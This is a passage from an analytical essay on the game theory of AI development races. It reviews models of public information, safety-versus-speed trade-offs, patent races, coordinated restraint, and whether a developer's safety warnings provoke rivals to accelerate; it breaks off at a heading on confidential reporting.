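This calculation treats the public error as a fixed number. Angeletos and Werning instead make the public signal the price of an asset that agents trade before deciding whether to attack. Agents with better private information trade on it more aggressively, so the price becomes a more accurate signal. In their basic model, the error in the price is proportional to the variance of the private error. If the private error is 0.1 and the price error is 0.4, the condition holds. Halving the private error to 0.05 reduces the price error to 0.1 and the limit to 0.025, so the condition fails and several outcomes become possible where there was one.

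They find much the same when agents watch a noisy measure of how many others are attacking. AI developers who follow one another's hiring and chip orders may be in a similar position, since they can learn more from a company's purchases when that company is well informed.

The condition also fails when the leader chooses the public signal deliberately, as in the signalling game of Angeletos and colleagues. What a safety budget reveals then depends on rivals' expectations, so an analyst must know which equilibrium the players are in before assigning the budget an error σ_z. The condition is better suited to news whose timing and size were not chosen to influence rivals, such as an accidental leak or an outside evaluator's test results.

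### When public news does harm

Financial markets often react strongly when central bankers repeat what everyone already knows. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, argue that this can be rational, because each trader learns from a public statement what the others have heard. Two years later they asked whether such reactions are harmful.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large number of people who each choose an action. Everyone wants an action close to the true state θ and also close to what others choose. In an AI race, the action could be a rival's level of effort and θ the effort that would suit the leader's real strength. Each person receives

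−(1 − w)(action − θ)² − w(own distance − average distance)

"Own distance" is the average squared gap between this person's action and everyone else's, and "average distance" is its mean across the population. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching others. Matching is zero-sum because those closest to the crowd gain exactly what the rest lose, so average welfare depends only on how close actions are to θ.

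Each person's best action is (1 − w) times the expected state plus w times the expected average action. Let y be a public signal with precision α, and x a private signal with precision β. The only equilibrium is

action = [αy + (1 − w)βx] / [α + (1 − w)β]

Someone who cared only about θ would weight the signals by α and β. Someone who also wants to match others shrinks the weight on the private signal by the factor 1 − w, because the public signal is a better guide to what other people believe. Suppose private signals are eight times as precise as the public one. A person's own estimate of θ then puts a weight of 0.89 on the private signal. The weight falls to 0.79 in that person's estimate of the average estimate, and to 0.70 in their estimate of what others think the average estimate is. After enough of these layers, only the public signal counts.

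The average loss, measured as the expected squared distance from θ, is

loss = [α + (1 − w)²β] / [α + (1 − w)β]²

Differentiating with respect to α shows that a more precise public signal raises the loss exactly when w is above one half and

β/α > 1 / [(2w − 1)(1 − w)]

A more precise public signal can hurt people only if their private signals are already much more precise than it is: more than 8 times as precise if w is 0.75, and more than 12.5 times if w is 0.6. If w is one half or less, people do not overreact to the public signal enough for extra precision to hurt. If w is close to 1, they almost ignore their private signals, so a better public signal nearly always helps them.

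The next table gives the losses when w is 0.75 and private precision is 16. The last column shows the loss if everyone weighted the signals only by accuracy.

| Public precision | Weight on the public signal | Weight justified by accuracy | Loss | Loss with accurate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
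| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.078 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.031 |

The loss is greatest at a public precision of 2, one eighth of the private precision. At that precision, people give the public signal three times the weight its precision justifies, so any error in it shifts everyone's action three times as much as it should. More precise private signals always reduce the loss. But if private information takes resources to gather, a public signal gives people less reason to gather it.

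For AI, this result has little bearing on whether visible safety spending speeds rivals up on average. The public signal is as likely to be too low as too high, and average effort in the model is the same whatever the precision. But the rivals make the same mistake at the same time. If a stronger leader calls for more effort, a safety measure that makes the leader look stronger than it is could lead all of them to put in too much effort, or too little if it makes the leader look weaker.

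### How narrow the harmful range is

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion many readers drew from it, that central banks should say less. The factor of 8 is the smallest possible, and it rises to 10⅔ when w is 5/8 or 7/8. Central banks devote far more resources to studying the economy than any single trader can, and the Federal Reserve's forecasts have beaten private ones. Svensson therefore thought it extremely unlikely that a trader's information could be eight times as precise as the bank's.

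He also found that having a public signal yields higher welfare than having none if the signal's precision exceeds (2w − 1)β, which is always less than β. In this model, a public signal at least as precise as private information therefore improves welfare for any value of w.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, but noted that the hurdle for having a public signal at all can be quite high when w is close to 1, and that whether a given signal clears it is an empirical question. They also questioned the assumption that private and public errors are independent. In their example, two people's private signals share a common error, and a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of that error, or an alternative that leaves out the contaminated data. With w at 0.5 and one plausible setting for the bank's data, the best estimate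 has half the variance of the alternative, but publishing it leads to a larger loss (0.389 versus 0.347). Svensson replied that it was more sensible to assume a smaller share of the common error in the bank's data, in which case publishing the best estimate is better.

Svensson's argument is weaker for AI than for central banks because a developer's safety spending is only a rough indicator of its strength, even though the developer knows that strength well. Suppose w is 0.75 and each rival can privately estimate the leader's advantage with an error of one month. Making the public signal slightly more precise would then do harm if its error was above about 2.8 months (the square root of 8). Having the signal would be worse than having none if its error was above about 1.4 months. A budget or a six-week pause could easily be that imprecise. But rivals' private estimates may be much less accurate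 than this example assumes. Their errors may also be correlated, since analysts at several companies can rely on the same leaked test score.

### Whether matching others is worth anything

In the Morris and Shin model, nobody outside the contest benefits when people match one another. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows how much the model's results depend on this by comparing two quantities in a broad family of games with many small players. The *equilibrium degree of coordination* is how much each player's best action rises when the average action rises by one unit. The *socially optimal degree of coordination* is the response that would make players' use of information maximise average welfare.

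In the Morris and Shin model, the equilibrium degree of coordination is w and the optimal degree is zero, so players respond too strongly to public news. In a model of investment where each firm's return rises with total investment, the optimal degree is twice the equilibrium degree, so firms coordinate too little. A more precise public signal therefore always raises welfare in the investment model, even though public news makes investment more volatile there too.

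Angeletos and Pavan sort games by where the inefficiency comes from:

- If players use information efficiently, more information of either kind always helps.
- If they would choose well with perfect information but coordinate too much or too little without it, greater accuracy still helps. Only a change in how much of their information is shared can do harm.
- If they would choose badly even with perfect information, both private and public information can make things worse.

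A safety measure could lead rivals to race or to show restraint, and the two responses probably fit different models. If developers slow down more readily when others do, and each one's caution makes the rest safer, then matching one another has social value, much as in the investment model, and a clear public signal of caution could help. If they speed up only to avoid falling behind one another, the contest over position is more like the one in Morris and Shin's model.

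If each rival gains less from racing when others race, rivals will rely more on private information than its accuracy justifies. For example, Angeletos and Pavan find that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, more precise private information always raises their total profits. More precise public information can lower those profits if each firm would cut its output by more than one unit for every one-unit rise in average output.

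### When the measure itself carries the news

Rivals learn about the leader by watching it act, so a safety measure can't be separated from the information it reveals as easily as a central bank's announcement can be separated from its interest rate. *The signaling role of policy actions* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2010) studies a central bank with this problem, whose policy instrument affects the economy directly and also reveals the bank's assessment of the economy to firms.

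Some of the shocks in the model affect mark-ups, the margins that firms add to their costs. The bank cannot neutralise these shocks, and firms that know more about them react more strongly and cause larger distortions. The bank therefore distorts its policy to shape what firms believe. Greater transparency always lowers welfare in this setting, but the information that firms draw from the bank's policy instrument raises welfare when coordination among them is valuable enough. A visible act therefore does not necessarily do harm, even where more open communication does.

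By analogy, a developer worried about informing rivals might distort its safety work, perhaps by spending less than the danger calls for or by choosing less visible measures. The harm would then include weaker protection against accidents as well as whatever rivals learned. But the analogy is loose, because the central bank tries to maximise welfare and a developer may be trying to beat its rivals.

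### Harm to people outside the race

Some assumptions behind these results are doubtful for AI. The models have very many players, whereas a few companies lead AI development. Angeletos and Pavan's results also require a single equilibrium and payoffs with diminishing returns, and a race in which the winner takes most of the prize may have neither.

The most serious problem is that racing can harm third parties. If everyone in the Morris and Shin model knew θ, they would all set their actions equal to θ, and no other outcome would be better. But developers who knew a leader's strength exactly might still race harder than is good for the people an accident would hurt.

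Angeletos and Pavan's nearest example is an investment whose private return θ₂ is uncertain. Each unit invested also costs others λθ₂, where λ is between 0 and 1, so the damage per unit is greatest when the private return is highest. Each investor puts in an amount equal to its estimate of θ₂. If V is the variance of those estimates, which is zero without information and grows as information improves, the welfare gain from information is

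(½ − λ) × V

When λ is above one half, any information about θ₂ lowers welfare, whether private or public. In a race, θ₂ would be what a rival gains from extra effort. If the damage to outsiders rose with that gain and exceeded half of it, rivals would do less harm knowing nothing about how contestable the lead was, whatever the ratio of private to public precision.

How precise rivals' own information must be depends on how the damage from each unit of effort varies over time. If each unit always did the same damage, better information would change the timing of racing but not its average amount, so expected harm would stay the same.

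If damage rises faster than effort, public errors become more costly. Private errors tend to cancel out across the industry, while a public error moves everyone together, a point that Morris and Shin make about a central bank that cares about average activity. Suppose outsiders lose d times the square of the rivals' average effort, measured on the same scale as the loss in the table. Adding this to the Morris and Shin model, with θ given, changes the condition for harm from more public precision to

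α/β < (1 − w) × [1 − 2(1 − w)/(1 + d)]

When d is zero, this reduces to the original condition. When d is 1 and w is 0.75, extra public precision does harm once private signals are more than about 5.3 times as precise as the public signal, compared with 8 times under the original condition. When d is 1 and w is 0.5, where Morris and Shin found no harm at any level of precision, the factor is 4. Svensson's range is therefore too narrow for a technology whose risks grow faster than the effort put into it. How much too narrow depends on d and w, and nobody has estimated either for AI developers.

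## How rivals respond once they learn a developer's strength

In the last section, each rival based its effort on the leader's strength, but that section did not establish whether rivals put in more or less effort against a stronger leader. Economists who model technology races work this out by taking what rivals know about one another as given and calculating how much safety each would give up to win.

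In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that race to build the first AI and can finish sooner by skimping on safety. They assumed this AI would be very powerful. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. To their surprise, information about the teams' capabilities also increased the danger.

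In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives luck a larger role and finds that information can also make a race safer. Its players are states competing for a military technology, but an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described the same kind of race as one for advanced AI. The reasoning also applies to companies.

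### Trading safety for performance

Two developers compete. Each has a capability x, fixed before the race, which can lie anywhere between 0 and an upper limit μ with equal probability. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance:

performance = x − s

The winner deploys the technology. The deployment goes well with probability s, where s is the winner's own value, and otherwise a disaster harms both developers equally. A developer receives 1 if it wins and deploys safely, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *enmity*, η, measures how much a developer minds losing. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1, barely better than a disaster.

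*Decisiveness*, m, measures how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first developer wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

A developer whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues studied the limit of infinite m, where the better performer always wins.

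Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. Developers know no one's capability under no information, only their own under private information, and both their own and their rivals' under public information. A leak moves a race only part of the way from private to public information, because rivals learn about the leader while the leader may still know little about them. The model does not cover this one-sided case.

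### Close gaps and wide gaps

Suppose the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public. The developer that is behind can still win if it cuts its safety far enough below the leader's. Let the leader's safety be s and the gap in capability Δ. By overtaking, the laggard would receive slightly less than s − Δ. By staying behind, it receives (1 − η)s. Overtaking therefore pays whenever ηs is greater than Δ, and the leader can prevent it only by keeping its own safety down to

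leader's safety with public information = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 or more can maintain perfect safety. If the gap is 0.45, the leader's safety falls to 0.5, and if it is 0.09, safety falls to 0.1, a 90% chance of disaster. The leader wins in all these cases, but only because it cuts its own safety so far that the laggard gains nothing by cutting further. When a small gap becomes known, much of the added danger therefore comes from the leader's response to its rival.

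With private information, a developer has to weigh its safety against the whole range of rivals it might face. Suppose every developer sets its safety at a fraction a of its capability. If one of them gives up a small amount of safety ε, it loses ε whenever it wins, which happens with probability x/μ. In return, it beats rivals that are up to ε/(1 − a) more capable than itself. It meets such a rival with probability ε/[(1 − a)μ], and each extra victory is worth ηax. The loss and the gain are equal when a = 1/(1 + η), so

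safety with private information = x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1

More capable developers choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. With enmity at 0.9, each developer divides its own capability by 1.9.

A leader with a capability of 0.95 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both sides then learn that the rival's capability is 0.86, the leader's safety drops to 0.1. If the rival's capability is 0.5, the leader's safety doesn't change, and if it is 0.05, the leader can be perfectly safe. For any leader with a capability below 1.9, public information is dangerous when the rival has more than about 53% of the leader's capability and helpful when it has less.

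### Whether public information is riskier on average

To compare the conditions, we can average the winner's chance of disaster over all possible pairs of developers. When the better performer always wins, the results are

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²), if μ is at least η

private risk = 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + η)], if μ is at most 1 + η

private risk = (1 + η)²/(3μ²), if μ is greater

The next table gives the risks calculated from the model when enmity is 0.9.

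| Capabilities range from 0 to | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

When capabilities range from 0 to 1, even the most capable developer with private information chooses a safety level of only 0.53. Public information makes close races less safe, but it raises safety in the others by slightly more.

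When capabilities range from 0 to 4, every developer with a capability above 1.9 is perfectly safe without knowing anything about its rival, and the winner is above that level in about 77% of races. Public information can only make these winners less safe. It reduces the leader's safety below 1 whenever the gap between the developers is less than 0.9, which happens in about 40% of races. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a dangerous race under public information requires only that the rival be close to the leader, whereas under private information it requires both developers to be weak. As the range widens, races between two weak developers become rare much faster than close races do.

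So Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information adds danger depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary. Public information is the safer condition up to a capability range of about 1.44 when enmity is 0.9, and up to about 1.67 when enmity is 0.5.

Having no information is never riskier than having private information. A developer that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, and knows its rival has the same problem. But this is mainly a theoretical benchmark, since AI companies test their own models and know at least roughly how capable they are.

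### How much a small advantage matters

The limiting case exaggerates the danger of a close race, because the slightest advantage decides it. If two developers are known to be equally capable, their safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. With finite decisiveness, a developer in such a race that gives up a small amount of safety ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Each extra victory is worth ηs, and the lost safety costs it ε in the half of races it would win anyway. Balancing the two gives

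safety of two equal rivals = 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.9, equal rivals remain perfectly safe while m is below about 2.2, but their safety falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. News that a rival is close should therefore do little harm in a race that depends largely on luck, where m is low.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44. Races were safer with public information than with private information when decisiveness was below about 6, and riskier when it was above. As decisiveness falls from a high level, rivals that know they are close quickly restore their safety, because a small advantage no longer decides the race. Developers with private information respond more slowly, because the winner is usually well ahead of the loser and a modest fall in decisiveness barely changes either one's chance of winning.

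The figure of 6 applies only to these settings. In the table above, public and private information are equally risky at a range of 1.44 when decisiveness is unlimited, so the advantage of private information in this simulation must shrink again at very high levels of decisiveness. When capabilities range only from 0 to 1, public information is still slightly safer when decisiveness is unlimited.

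Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the effects of gaps with Cold War cases, including Sputnik, which revealed a close race, and the supposed missile gap, in which secrecy led the United States to believe it was far behind.

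Amodei described the leading American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so if a safety measure revealed one company's strength to the others, they would usually learn that the race was close. It is much less certain that a lead of a few months would be decisive. It might be if AI systems soon do most AI research and the first company to reach that point extends its lead. If customers can switch easily between similar models, a short lead is worth less, and companies gain less by cutting safety to get one.

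### Accidents by the loser and other complications

The basic model counts only the winner's safety, but a company in second place can also cause an accident, so Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to count the loser's safety too. Developers then choose less safety, because part of the benefit of each one's caution goes to its rival. In the no-information case with a range of 1, enmity of 0.9 and unlimited decisiveness, safety falls from 0.56 if only the winner's choice matters to 0.31 if both count equally. Risk also rose in their simulations of public information as the loser's safety became more important.

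A wide gap between rivals may also increase the risk. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard that finds losing unacceptable may take the chance of deploying something unsafe.

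Under all three information conditions, developers choose at least as much safety on average when a disaster would harm them more. If a safety measure convinces rivals both that the leader is close and that the technology is more harmful than they thought, the two beliefs have opposite effects on how much safety they choose.

In the model, each developer's capability and budget are fixed, so a rival can respond to news only by changing its safety level. It cannot hire more researchers, buy more chips, or leave the race, although Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that staying out may sometimes be the best choice. The model therefore explains when rivals reduce safety, but not when they expand their capability work or abandon it.

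### Leads that make rivals give up

In research on patent races, rivals can quit. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 28, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. Each breakthrough takes a company ten months on average, with random timing, and research costs each company 1 a month. A company that has made no breakthrough and believes its rival has made none expects to win half the time. Its expected prize is 14 and it expects to spend 12.5 on research, so it continues. If it learns that its rival has already made one breakthrough, its chance of winning drops to a quarter. Its expected prize is then 7, less than the 7.5 it would expect to spend on research, so it should quit.

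The same news has the opposite effect on a company that has secretly made a breakthrough. It now knows that the race is level and nearly over. It has an expected prize of 14 for about five months of research, and would have good reason to pay to move faster if it could. Kocourek (2020) describes this pattern in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, where a known success discourages a rival without a breakthrough and speeds up a rival that has one.

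In a 2021 version of the work, Kocourek found that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not done so and research is costly. If research cost nothing, the company in the example would continue as long as it had any chance of winning. According to Ding, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out in a newer version when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research.

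Revealing a lead can also discourage rivals by showing that the leader intends to persist. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, found that a leading innovator sometimes publishes partial results even though they help its rival, because publishing signals commitment to the project and may lead the rival to drop out. An expensive safety programme for an unreleased model might have a similar effect, since few companies would pay for one if they expected to abandon the model.

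Rivals may also learn from news of progress that a project is feasible. Ding reports that Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that reveal both feasibility and a wider lead, and that firms in their model disclose a milestone when doing so discourages rivals more than it encourages them. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models two players who each receive evidence about whether a project is worth pursuing. They invest later when the evidence is more likely to be private, because a rival's inactivity might mean that the rival has seen bad news. Making the evidence public removes this reason to wait.

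Even a rival that stays in the race may change what it works on. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that divide their resources between developing a product with their current technology and looking for a faster technology. When firms can see each other's technologies, they respond to a rival's discovery by putting a larger share of their resources into development. An AI company might similarly drop long-term research to finish its next model sooner.

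In contest theory, *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena, 2021) examines when an organiser should reveal contestants' strengths to make them try as hard as possible. The best policy is to reveal their strengths if both contestants are strong and conceal them otherwise. By this logic, a leak is most likely to increase effort when the leader and the rival are both highly capable.

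These results make deterrence possible for AI, but less likely than for patents. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so Kocourek's condition about costly research probably holds. But a patent race has only one winner, while the second-best AI company can still sell its models, so it loses less by continuing when it is behind. A lead of a few months also usually looks possible to overcome. Companies that were already well behind are the most likely to give up.

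### Restraint when progress is hidden

In the models so far, a developer that learns about a leader either races harder, restores its safety or quits. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it can also slow down on the understanding that the leader will too. The model has two firms that adjust their speed continuously, and safety advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. A firm's profit rises at a rate α as it develops its own technology and falls at a rate β as its rival's technology develops.

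Suppose there is a constant risk λ of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. An equilibrium with pacing exists if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and one in which both firms always race exists if λ is at most (1 − g)α. Between these limits, both equilibria exist.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, however wide the gap. The leader may wait for it, and the two then advance together only as fast as safety improves. A rival's acceleration could therefore be the first step towards joint restraint. But if the leader's technology is too far ahead of safety, waiting would sacrifice too much growth, so the leader keeps racing.

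This behaviour relies on each firm seeing the other's progress at once. If new models stay internal for a time L before rivals can see them, a firm that cheats gains a lasting lead of (1 − g)L, and pacing is sustainable only if that lead is not worth the added risk. With a constant risk between the two limits above and a discount rate r, the condition is

1/A − e^(−AL) × (1/A − 1/B) ≤ 1/[r − g(α − β)]

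where A = r − α + βg + λ and B = A + β(1 − g). The left side is the value of secretly racing and the right side is the value of pacing.

Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If the risk of disaster is 6% a year, the firms can sustain pacing only if they learn of each other's progress within about ten months. The longest workable lag rises to about 2.7 years if the risk is 7.5%, and to about 6.1 years if it is 9%. Below 5%, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and at 10% or above, they can sustain it however long the lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick observation makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Ding cites this model, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and *The simple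 game theory of AI race* by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026) as work on how gaps in what competitors can observe affect risk-taking and restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Visible safety investments might also reveal progress sooner, though more crudely. If building a stronger model forces a company to spend more on safeguards that outsiders notice, the company has less to gain from racing in secret. Such a leak makes a close race more dangerous in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but here it would help sustain restraint. However, a company that meant to cheat would have a reason to hide its safeguards too, or to do without them.

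### How quickly rivals must notice a pause

News of a firm's restraint also takes time to reach its rivals. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster can occur only while at least one of them is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

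If the news arrives late, the first firm to stop loses ground while its rival continues, and it remains exposed to a disaster in the meantime. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In a version where profits depend on capability as above and the risk λ is constant and greater than α, this equilibrium exists if the average delay is longer than

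(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With the paper's illustrative values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time, or 15 years if the rates are annual. If detection takes less time than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The limit is longer for more dangerous technologies, because racing forever is then worth less. Each firm still prefers the other to stop first, so some delay remains, but it becomes short as detection improves.

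The conclusion changes if firms doubt each other's willingness to stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival might never stop, whatever it sees. Firms willing to stop can then coordinate in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. Faster news makes it safer to stop first. But it also means that a firm loses less by breaking the agreement and continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops.

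Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the same illustrative values, the firms can coordinate by stopping on an agreed date if news takes three years on average to arrive. If it takes one year, neither an agreed date nor one firm stopping first works, and both race until disaster. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

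Faster news does harm only when firms' beliefs fall within a narrow range. According to calculations from the paper's formulas, that is when each firm sees roughly a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above that range, faster news helps firms stop, and below it, faster news either helps or makes no difference.

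## Models of safety disclosures that reveal progress

The race models in the last section take what rivals know as given. But a developer that finds a danger in its own AI model can often choose whether to disclose it, and rivals who understand this will draw conclusions from both its warnings and its silence. Ding analyses this choice in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. The developer in Ding's analysis publishes evidence instead of spending money, so the results need adapting before they apply to visible safety investments.

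### A warning with two audiences

A developer tests its own AI. It privately learns whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and whether its research has reached a milestone that gives it a lead that rivals can contest. Advanced developers, those that have reached the milestone, are more likely to find such evidence, but other developers sometimes find it too.

A developer with evidence of a hazard can publish a warning or stay silent. Without evidence, it must stay silent because nobody could verify the claim. Before publishing, the developer must validate the finding and remove details that would help attackers, and only the developer knows how much effort this will take. A warning proves that the hazard exists but contains no direct information about the developer's progress. Outsiders respond to a warning by patching software or restricting access, which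 makes an accident less likely. A single rival also sees whether the developer published a warning, and either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run.

In Ding's numerical example, accelerating is worth 10 to the rival if the developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It costs the rival 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because haste is then more likely to cause an accident that harms both companies. After a warning, the rival accelerates only if it thinks the developer is advanced with a probability of at least

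u = (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6

Before any warning, the rival has no reason to accelerate. Tests reveal a hazard in 20% of projects. Of the developers with a hazard, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without, so 22% are advanced overall. The rival would give up 3.6 to accelerate and gain only 2.2 on average.

Now suppose the rival saw one hazard finding picked at random. It would think the developer 70% likely to be advanced, so accelerating would bring 7 and cost 6. Ding proves that voluntary warnings provoke pursuit at least some of the time if a randomly chosen finding would make the rival accelerate, and never do otherwise. If q is the share of developers with hazard evidence that are advanced, the condition is

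q > u

This condition fails if the rival is worried enough about the hazard. If a confirmed hazard added 4 to the rival's costs instead of 3, u would rise to 0.7 and no warning would lead to pursuit. The condition also fails if dangerous findings are no more common in advanced projects than in others, because a warning then makes rushing look more dangerous without being evidence of progress.

### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

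Pursuit costs an advanced developer 3 and any other developer 1, because the advanced one has a more valuable lead to lose. Let b be the developer's return from reporting, which combines the value it places on a lower accident risk with any outside reward. Let x be the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning. The developer reports if

cost of reporting ≤ b − x × loss from pursuit

Suppose reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, and b is 4. If the rival never responded to warnings, a third of advanced developers with evidence would report, and so would a third of the others with evidence. The rival would then conclude that 70% of warnings came from advanced developers, and would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, advanced developers would report only when the cost was below 1, and others when it was below 3. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from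 advanced developers, too few to make accelerating worthwhile.

In equilibrium, advanced developers report 18% of their hazard findings, other developers report 28%, and the rival accelerates after about 61% of warnings. At these reporting rates, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and waiting.

A developer facing a reporting cost of 3 would publish a finding only if the developer was not advanced. The rival knows this, so when it sees a published finding, it accepts the hazard as proven but puts the chance that the developer is advanced at 60% instead of 70%. The rival learns much less from silence, because most silent developers have found nothing. Silence lowers its estimate of the chance that the developer is advanced from 22% to about 20%.

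Ding also considers rivals whose costs of accelerating differ, perhaps because some have spare computing power. The 61% probability of pursuit is then the chance that the rival's costs are low enough to make it worthwhile, so the company need not be deciding at random.

Whether more or less advanced developers disclose depends on what they stand to lose or gain from publicity. If a developer's lead were too large for its rival to close, news of progress would discourage the rival, as in some patent races, and advanced developers would have more reason to disclose. Ding also contrasts the model with work by Heinle and colleagues (2025) on company accounts, where firms with better long-term prospects have more incentive to publish short-term forecasts, even though these attract competing investment. An AI company that needs to impress investors might behave more like those firms.

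If the return from reporting is low enough (1 or less in the example), a second equilibrium exists in which nobody issues a warning. Developers expect the rival to take any warning as proof of progress and accelerate, so they issue none, and the rival never has reason to revise that belief. Ding regards this outcome as fragile because less advanced developers lose less from pursuit and so have more to gain by issuing a warning. A rival that understood this would attribute an unexpected warning to one of them and would not accelerate.

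### How rewards change accident risk

As before, each warning cuts the accident probability by 3 percentage points and each pursuit adds 4. Without warnings, the accident probability is 3.6%. The next table shows the effect of raising the return from reporting through an outside reward, such as a subsidy. Ding gives most of these figures, and the rest follow from the model's formulas.

| Outside reward | Total return b | Advanced developers reporting | Other developers reporting | Pursuit per warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
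|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Unsubsidised warnings always lower accident risk in this model. The developer would lose 25 in an accident, so a 3-point reduction in the probability is worth 0.75 to it. Without a reward, this is its only reason to report. If it expected the rival's haste to add more risk than the warning removed, it would stay silent. Its willingness to bear the cost of reporting therefore shows that the warning does more good than harm:

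accident loss × (risk removed − expected risk added) ≥ reporting cost + expected competitive loss − reward

When the reward is zero, the right side is positive for almost every developer that reports, so the left side must be positive too. But a reward can make reporting worthwhile even when the left side is negative.

A moderate reward still helps in the example, because the developer ignores the harm that an accident would do to others and so reports too rarely. The best reward is 1.725. Above that, the extra pursuit reduces safety more than the extra warnings improve it, and above 4.2 the public would be safer with no warnings at all. The best reward is smaller for a developer with more to lose from an accident. If its loss were 140 or more instead of 25, with the rest of the example unchanged, any reward would increase the risk.

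In the model, favourable publicity or legal protection for companies that report would have the same effect as a government reward. The guarantee for unrewarded warnings also assumes that the developer and the rival face the same accident. It can fail if a warning mainly protects the developer's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

Raising the reward from 1.725 to 3.25 increases the number of warnings by about 60% and the frequency of pursuit by about 160%, but the share of warnings from advanced developers stays at 60%. An observer could therefore easily miss the added pursuit. The higher reward leads more advanced developers to warn, and the rival responds by accelerating more often, which drives some of them back into silence until the rival is again indifferent about accelerating. The share stays at exactly 60% only if the rival has a single known cost of accelerating.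 When that cost varies, a higher reward raises the share slightly, and pursuit still becomes more frequent.

These results also depend on warnings helping defenders as much as Ding assumes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a study of how to release AI models responsibly, discusses earlier research in which publishing a software flaw helps attackers reconstruct it, while the update protects only users who install it. Suppose attackers' gains reduced the net benefit of each warning from 3 points to 2. With a reward of 3.25, pursuit would follow 57% of warnings, above the new break-even rate of 50%, so warnings would add to the risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* also suggests that disclosure may help attackers less as AI makes flaws easy to find, because attackers will discover them anyway. Defenders would then have a head start only while they had a newer model than the attackers.

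### Reporting in confidence

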